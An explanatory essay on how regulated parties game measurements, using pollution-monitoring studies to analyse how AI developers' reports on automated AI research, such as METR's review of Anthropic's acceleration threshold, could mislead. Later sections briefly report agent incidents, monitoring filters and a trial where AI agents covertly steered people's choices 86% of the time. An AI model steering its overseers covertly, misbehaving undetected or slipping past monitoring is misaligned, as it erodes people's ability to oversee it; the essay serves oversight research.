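Another way to stop people from skewing readings is to automate the measurement. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution, and the central government judged city leaders partly on the results. During its "war on pollution", China switched the cities to automatic monitors on different dates.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch to automatic monitors, in 654 comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become that much dirtier on the day each city automated. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

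An earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found that the underreporting was larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. New instruments can give higher readings even if the old figures were reported honestly, but that would not obviously produce this pattern. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that the old figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

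Automatic monitors made it harder to make up readings, but officials could still interfere with the air that reached the sensors. City environmental bureaus ran the new stations at first. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and that officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers.

In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid directly. It gave each firm cities scattered across several provinces, partly to keep the firms from growing close to local officials. City governments then paid the firms through other contracts. The probability that a city had awarded one to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

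After these contracts, pollution reported by the stations fell while satellite measurements didn't change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the contracts undid 65% to 130% of what the reform had achieved in those cities. Cities also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against companies within 15 kilometres of a monitor, perhaps because they no longer needed real reductions there.

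Paying auditors centrally is therefore not enough if the company can reward them in some other way. An AI developer could, for example, buy consulting or model testing from the organisation that audits it. A ban on such deals would help, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that China did not impose one because firms might then have declined to run the monitors. A government could face the same problem with AI audits because there are so few qualified auditors.

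### Pollution on the days when monitors are off

In the United States, many particle monitors use filters that a technician has to collect by hand. To save money, EPA let a large share of sites measure only one day in six. It published the calendar in advance. By EPA's 1993 estimates, a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it ran daily. A county that exceeds the pollution limit faces stricter and more expensive controls, so it has a reason to keep pollution low on the days it is measured.

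*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to track air pollution around 1,193 of these sites on every day of the cycle. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, on average. The gap was more than 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when they had been far below it.

Several comparisons suggest that people were responding to the monitoring schedule. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors on the same schedule that measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a monitor shut down, the gap around it disappeared. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others, so people had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to the next day.

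Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. This affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't account for most of the gap. Gaps were also larger in places with many wood product makers, which often run below capacity and can probably adjust their output more easily than power stations can.

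Zou found no significant gap at sites that measured one day in three, which suggested that more frequent checks might solve the problem, but later data cast doubt on this. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that from 2014 to 2020, pollution near one-in-three-day sites was about 9% higher on days when the monitors were off. Its results for one-in-six-day sites were inconclusive. The data came from a model that combined satellite values with the monitors' own readings, so some of the difference could come from how the model handled days without a reading. The office found no proof of deliberate behaviour at any particular site.

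Even daily monitors are sometimes turned off for maintenance, and local agencies choose when. The Inspector General found that pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. EPA could hardly check the reason for each shutdown. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, it examined about 20 data points, while the agency would have submitted roughly 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years the audit covered.

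EPA agreed to restrict access to the monitoring calendar and to screen sites with satellite and other data. Keeping the dates from polluters costs less than running every monitor daily, but they can easily work out a schedule that follows a regular pattern. Giving them live access to readings can be even worse. Texas gave one company near-live data from a local monitor, and a news organisation alleged that the company used the data to time its emissions.

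### Random inspections and targeted ones

A regulator can make surprise inspections without choosing its targets at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, covering 960 plants. The researchers doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more.

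Inspectors had been using their discretion well. When they chose where to go, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues (2018) estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because random visits went to many plants that had little to clean up.

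This doesn't contradict the audit experiment, where each plant's auditor and the readings the colleges repeated were chosen at random. Random selection keeps a company from influencing a check and gives an unbiased picture of the whole industry, but it is a poor way to find the worst offenders if the regulator already has a fair idea who they are. A regulator of AI companies could send most of its inspectors where it suspected trouble, inspect a smaller random sample to test its suspicions, and announce none of the inspections in advance.

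### When there is nothing to remeasure

Researchers could expose these false reports because pollution is a physical quantity. A second team could sample the same chimney ten days later, and a satellite could observe the same air. But whether AI "led" a research task last month is a judgement about finished work, and nobody can check it by taking a new measurement.

The closest equivalent to a back-check would be to have a second person grade the same tasks from the company's records. Suppose the auditor and the second grader, both honest, would disagree on 30 of every 100 tasks, with the auditor's grade lower on 15 and higher on 15. If the auditor then marks ten more tasks down from AL4 to AL3 to please the company, the auditor's grade will be lower on 25 tasks and higher on 15. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in that direction about one time in 13, so the regulator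 couldn't prove much. With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, chance would produce such a split less than one time in a million.

Back-checks could therefore catch a biased auditor of AI research if they covered enough tasks, but they would miss a mistake that both graders made, for example because both relied on the company's description of who had made a decision. A company that runs its own logging software also has the same opportunity as the Chinese cities that ran their own monitoring stations, because it can leave some of its agents' work out of the log.

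Unlike air filters, logs can record every day at little extra cost, so an auditor can wait until the month has ended to choose which days to examine. By then, engineers can no longer review more carefully on those days.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes what a monitor is supposed to observe and checks whether the monitor reports the change. The equivalent for AI research would be a seeded test, in which a known flaw is placed in a process to measure how often reviewers catch it. This gives the auditor a right answer to compare with the reviewers' work, though it can't show what share of the research AI is leading.

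## Anthropic's acceleration threshold and METR's outside review

The best-documented case of a developer reporting on how much AI speeds up its research is from 2026, when Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examine the question. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but acknowledged in a private version of the same report that it plausibly had. METR then spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published assessment. Anthropic did all of this voluntarily. METR found no bad faith, and the events can be explained without it.

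### The February report and its staff survey

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

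Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. A small sample is a problem even if everyone answers accurately. If a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all 20 say no, up to 14% of the whole staff could still think the answer is yes, at the 95% confidence level.

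Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was small, but METR caught it only because it could see more than the published summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

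METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had looked for full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. For example, a company whose engineers still approve every experiment might be running five times as many as it could without AI.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report: its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. The absence of such reports is useful evidence about a model the public can try, but it would be worthless for one that a developer used only internally. Because Anthropic planned to correct the report, METR also wrote an updated review, but it told readers to rely on the original review.

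### A threshold of twice the earlier speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules for managing risk as its models become more capable. The version that took effect in July 2026 contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

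- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This threshold can detect the kind of change METR said the February report missed, because a company can cross it while people are still making the decisions. But it is much harder to measure than the size of a model. Anthropic has to put a number on "overall capabilities", choose the right earlier period to compare against, and separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time.

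### Public and private wording in August

Anthropic published its next risk report, which ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main codebases and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary published the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less sure of this rating than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests, which could no longer show how much the models were improving.

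METR read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two:

| | Public report | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI | "not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Uncertainty | Not yet at 2 | Estimate more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

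The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company thought it might already have passed 2. Carmakers' fuel ratings that cluster just on the favourable side of a cut-off create a similar problem, although one estimate from one company isn't enough to tell whether anyone aimed for that side.

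In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold concerns how fast models are improving, and models can improve quickly while still too weak to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

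The review came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report, and until then the public had only the August wording. If Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old speed, it made more progress in those twelve weeks than it would previously have made in five months. An outside review could have started sooner. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the power to request one but had not used it.

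### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published its main assessment on the same day as the review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined records of training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

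This was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic set the limits and could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.

Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. Anthropic also chose its reviewer, inviting METR, but METR is funded by donations and took no fee. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

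Midway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the division. This matters because California's December bill would cap a similar share of computing power, and even the deepest outside review so far did not confirm such a figure.

### How METR measured the speed

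METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is, so researchers can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks.

METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. It then compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or nearly two years of earlier progress in one year.

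That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. The size of a ten-point gain depends on how the scale is built, and stretching the upper end makes recent progress look faster. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, along with other choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

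When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason, according to METR, is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Another is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the wider comparison less reliable.

Anthropic had published its own estimates shortly before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company put the figure at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 in the documents for a later Haiku model. Including recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. A developer that reported only on released models could therefore have stayed further below the threshold without misstating any score.

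| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, with a later Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR, one indicator from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR staff, taking all evidence together | About 2; would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

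Most of the team, but not all, shared the judgement in the last row. It depends partly on evidence the public can't see. It also covers only "well-specified" tasks, whose results can be graded, while Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities. Nobody yet knows how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

### Two sides of the same threshold

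The estimates are so close to 2 that small choices, such as which earlier period to compare against, can decide whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. For example, if an index rose by an average of 15 points a year during the reference period, by 18 a year in its best sustained stretch, and by 30 in the past year, progress is 2 times as fast as the average but only 1.7 times as fast as the best stretch. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month trend, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the "fastest sustained rate". METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But if AI was already helping noticeably by the end of those 19 months, the rate without AI was lower and the true acceleration is higher.

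Readers can also disagree about the shape of the trend. In the same example, the index could have jumped 6 points when one unusually good model arrived and climbed 24 points over the rest of the year, which is 1.6 times the old average. The total is still 30, but the jump may not happen again. A comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, redrew METR's chart in roughly this way and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the data well. METR had argued only against a jump with no lasting acceleration, and the unreleased models do make that explanation hard to defend.

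A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could use real results to argue that it had, citing 1.4, 1.63 or the "fastest sustained rate". A critic could also use real results to argue the opposite, citing 1.97, the upper half of METR's interval or the word "expects", since the policy also counts progress that Anthropic foresees.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the registration document for its share offering, which it filed the week METR published its review.

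That sounds more urgent than the August report, which may be partly because of progress between August and November and partly because of the audience. A company selling shares can face lawsuits over risks it left out, so it has good reason to err towards warning. A high figure might also have impressed investors, and it supported the September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down, reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But a high figure could also bring regulation, so it is hard to guess which way any bias would run.

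### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

The policy's second condition is even harder to judge. METR estimated that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It thought other factors probably contributed a lot to the speedup in late 2025, though it confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

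A rough calculation shows why the share matters. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times what it was. Anthropic would then be clearly below the threshold on a strict reading of "twice as fast because of AI", but nearly there if the total has to reach 2 with AI as a plausible main cause.

The comparison with OpenAI also gives a reason to doubt that AI assistants caused Anthropic's acceleration. In a comment thread titled *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist responds to METR's findings by pointing out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024. Few people credited AI assistants, because they were not yet good enough. The usual explanation was a new way of training models to reason by rewarding them for correct answers. Anthropic's scores show no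 such change in 2024, so its acceleration in late 2025 could be the same improvement a year later.

This account fits the public data about as well as METR's does. But it explains the start of the acceleration better than the continuation, and the continuation is the part METR mainly attributes to AI. METR's reasons for that are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh the two accounts properly.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers faster but credits it with less. The argument uses a simple model, in which

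software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. If labour and computing power grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in software progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half. Whether the rest counts as "due to AI" depends partly on definition, because the company might not have bought the extra computing power if AI had not made it useful. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but this does not settle how much computing power went to experiments.

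Staff estimates are inconclusive too. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had voted by adding emoji to a message. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise calls the eightfold rise in lines of code from the company's engineers "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

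A twelvefold gain for each researcher could still leave models improving only twice as fast. Cotra explains that capabilities grow partly through more computing power for training and partly through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). If progress on methods also depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, it rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the gain needed today at perhaps ten times, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

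The poll is a poor guide for the same reason. If experiments depend more on computing power than Cotra assumes, a twelvefold gain in labour could produce much less than a doubling.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used its right to redact material, and whether important findings depended on that material. The redactions included important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

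Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing a way to speed up research could speed up the whole industry, which many supporters of reporting want to prevent. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and the public could not tell the difference. METR saw the material and could object, but it noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

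The argument also applies much better to publication than to confidential disclosure. In November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the missing material, and conceded that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a copy of the full assessment in confidence by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity was no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

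### Cooperation and compulsion

Anthropic chose to be examined, so its case can't show how a developer would behave under a legal duty with penalties. Companies that invite reviewers may also have less to hide than those that don't. But the case does show how much room honest people have in describing the facts. Anthropic and METR broadly agreed about them, yet the public heard "not yet by a factor of 2" in August and "around twice" in November. A company facing a cap on computing power that took effect at exactly 2 could choose the reference period, the models and the wording with the cap in mind, and this case would offer a respectable precedent for each choice.

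METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025, after receiving more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging people's work was very low, but warned that its review practice relied on the developer's cooperation and would not withstand an attempt to game it. A year later METR had deeper access, but it still could not stop Anthropic from refusing a request for data or dropping part of the review.

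## How each measure of automated AI research could mislead

Anthropic's acceleration was either below its threshold or right at it, depending on which models and which earlier period the calculation included. Simpler measures leave room for similar choices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen such measures, ranging from logs of researchers' time to lists of what AI agents may do without permission. Pistillo and colleagues added several more in November, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures voluntarily.

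No government yet collects these figures under a legal requirement, so nobody has seen a developer game such a requirement. The figures in this table come from the companies themselves, and Pistillo and colleagues collected most of them. The ways a developer could make each measure look better are inferred from how the measure works and from what happened in other industries. A dash marks a measure without a confirmed recent figure.

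| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Anthropic: more than 90% of the code added to its codebase (November 2026) |
| Agents' working time | OpenAI: 5.7 agent workdays per human workday (November) |
| Automation levels | Anthropic: 26% of research work at AL4, more than 90% at AL3 or above (August) |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic: median estimate of 4 times as much output (March); about 12 times in informal polls (October) |
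| Headcount | — |
| Distribution of computing power | — |
| Capital share of research spending | — |
| AI use in major decisions | OpenAI: people still make them (September); no percentage |
| Incident counts | OpenAI: 19 published cases (mid-October) |

### Code and agents' working time

Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, AI wrote a few percent of the code the company added to its codebase. The share had passed 80% by May 2026 and 90% by November.

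AI's share of code can rise without AI taking over anyone's work. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, nobody would have done them. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a month and AI adds 9,000 lines of similar cleanup. AI's share is then 90%, although she writes as much as before. The share also doesn't show who decided what to write. It becomes less informative near 100%, where a rise of nine points, from 90% to 99%, means that people's share has fallen by nine-tenths.

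Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how far faster coding can raise output. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise would therefore mean AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now produce more code for each useful result. The first would matter much more for the speed of research, but counting lines of code doesn't distinguish between the two.

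A developer could lower its reported share of AI-written code by crediting each change to the engineer who edited and submitted it, or raise the share by crediting AI with every file it changed. Labels attached to code as it is written would expose both practices. Chan and colleagues cite a proposed standard for such labels from Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

OpenAI's main figure compares agents' working time with people's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put it at 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August, and by November it was 5.7. OpenAI says that its data cover most but not all agent use, and that "researcher" means anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Counting only the people who run experiments would probably raise the figure.

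Reported agent working time also depends on whether developers count time spent waiting. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. A developer with the same pattern would report about five times as much agent time if it counted all the time sessions were open rather than only the time they were active.

One large project can also dominate the ratio. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked 110,000 eight-hour days. In a research organisation of 1,000 people who each work 20 days a month, that project would add 5.5 to the month's ratio. A breakdown by project would show whether agents were doing more research across the organisation or mainly on one project.

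### Automation levels

An average can hide a line of research that AI leads from start to finish. Suppose a developer has ten lines of research with the same number of tasks in each. AI leads 20% of the tasks in nine of them and every task in the tenth, so the average is (9 × 20% + 100%) ÷ 10, or 28%. A second developer, whose AI leads 28% of the tasks in each of its ten lines, reports the same figure. Only the first developer has a line where people do nothing but supervise and approve, so an agent's bad decision there could carry through every step unless a supervisor noticed it.

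Anthropic's 26% is an average of this kind. The company also says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the research measured. That rules out AL5 in those parts, but AI could still be leading every task in some line of research at AL4.

Besides task-by-task levels, Pistillo and colleagues want a flag on any line in which AI leads every task. A developer could avoid the flag by leaving one small job in each line to a person, such as writing the weekly summary, or by reporting an AI-led line and another line as one. To detect this, an auditor would have to check whether the person's work ever changed what the agents did next.

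Both companies also publish how often their agents succeed. According to OpenAI, its agents handled harder tasks more successfully as 2026 went on, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Counts of these interventions have the same weaknesses as carmakers' disengagement counts.

The success rates depend on how companies count unclear cases. OpenAI uses AI to classify outcomes and leaves out those it can't determine. If agents clearly succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 20, and have unclear results on 20, the success rate is 75% without the unclear cases and 60% if they count as failures. OpenAI discloses the exclusion, so readers at least know to ask how many tasks were left out. Anthropic has Claude judge whether its sessions succeeded, and a more lenient judge would raise the rate even if the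 work stayed the same. Having people regrade a random sample would catch that.

### Staff surveys and headcount

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI, but Anthropic said it expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

Survey estimates of how much AI speeds up work can get the direction wrong. In a METR experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it. The slowdown is out of date because the experiment used tools from early 2025, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good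 reason to distrust surveys.

Survey answers can also drift over time. Chan and colleagues note that people may overrate a new tool because it is new, then underrate it once they expect more. A researcher whose AI does all her debugging may stop thinking of debugging as part of her job, and so leave her most automated task out of her answers.

A company that wanted a high survey result could question its heaviest AI users just after a new model arrived. An outside organisation could prevent that by asking a random sample of staff the same questions on fixed dates and publishing the response rate.

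Even accurate answers wouldn't show how much faster AI itself was improving. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. It guesses that about fivefold would be enough if people worked that much faster, and it reads a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold. The twelvefold gain in October's informal polls would be more than enough by the two lower estimates but far too little by Anthropic's.

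Headcount is easier to measure but harder to interpret. If AI does more of the research, a company might need fewer researchers. But Chan and colleagues warn that headcount could rise first, because each researcher can direct more AI agents and is worth more to the company until AI can also do the last few tasks holding up the research. Headcount can also fall because funding is short or the company changes strategy.

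A developer could look well staffed by counting managers and infrastructure engineers as researchers. Payroll records broken down by team would reveal most of this miscounting, but they wouldn't show whether a safety team still understood the work it was supposed to check.

### Computing power and capital share

Chan and colleagues define capital share as

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

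Capital share, the share of the research budget that goes to computing rather than salaries, should rise as AI takes over work from people. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on research staff, with no other costs, so its capital share is 80%. It then moves $3 billion of the computing from "research" to "product" in its accounts, while the same people keep using the same chips for the same work. Research computing is now $5 billion out of $7 billion, and capital share has fallen to 71%.

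The developer might be able to justify the change, since a training run for a model it plans to sell is both research and product development. Prices can also affect the capital share. If the cost of computing halved, the original developer would spend $4 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, and its capital share would fall to 67% even though it had automated just as much research. A bigger training run would raise the share without any increase in automation.

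Companies already separate out research spending for tax purposes, as Chan and colleagues point out. A regulator could compare a company's tax filings with its AI report and ask, for example, why the company classed the same $3 billion as research in the filings and as product development in the report.

The distribution of computing power is a more detailed measure, which divides a developer's computing between uses such as training, experiments, internal agents and serving customers. More computing for internal agents relative to customers would suggest more automation, but it could also result from weak sales. A more efficient agent would also do the same work with less computing, which could hide automation. Developers sort jobs into these categories themselves, and their sorting is hard to check without access to their clusters.

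Data published by OpenAI show how restricting one model can shift computing to others. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence about the model's hacking ability. The following week, computing for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI was not trying to get around a law, and it presented the data as a lesson for people who want to slow AI down. But a legal cap on one type of model or research would also free up chips, and developers would have the same reasons to use them for other work.

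Both companies have also published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that each developer adopt common limits based partly on loss and pause at each one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer close to a limit could therefore still build a much more capable model by putting its effort into the second stage.

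### AI use in major decisions

The amount of text that AI agents write is a poor guide to their influence, because a one-line recommendation to start a training run could matter more than 10,000 lines of code. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, but even that small share could influence those decisions.

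Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff whenever they make a major decision. Staff would record whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The answers would be subjective, and a senior researcher may not want to admit that AI did most of the thinking.

A person can also make the final choice without having much influence on it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. A company whose staff were steered this way could truthfully record a human decision every time.

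Anthropic tested its models' judgement more directly by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn and showing models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic points out that the comparison is not like-for-like, because it picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. A model could win 64% of these comparisons and still make worse choices than researchers usually do.

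To report less AI involvement, a developer could define "major" decisions narrowly or split the approval of one large training run into several smaller approvals. An auditor could compare the AI's first drafts with the final decisions across many cases to see how often people changed anything important. Lists of what agents may do without approval also need to be checked against logs of what agents did, because exceptions may be easy to get.

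### Incident counts and OpenAI's published cases

Companies can report only the incidents they know about. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 100 times in a year and it catches 80 cases, while another's misbehave 200 times and it catches 40. The first company reports twice as many incidents, even though its agents misbehave half as often, because it catches 80% of cases and the other catches only 20%. A regulator that penalised high counts would punish the better company.

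The share of incidents that companies detect is unknown. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and people review about 50 of them after AI has filtered and summarised the rest. The number of incidents the company finds must depend heavily on how well that filter works. The count also depends on what a company calls an incident. An agent that breaks a rule may have misread its instructions, and a company could leave such cases out, or combine a hundred similar acts into one incident. Testing the monitoring on known flaws could show roughly what share of incidents a company misses, which would make its count much easier to interpret.

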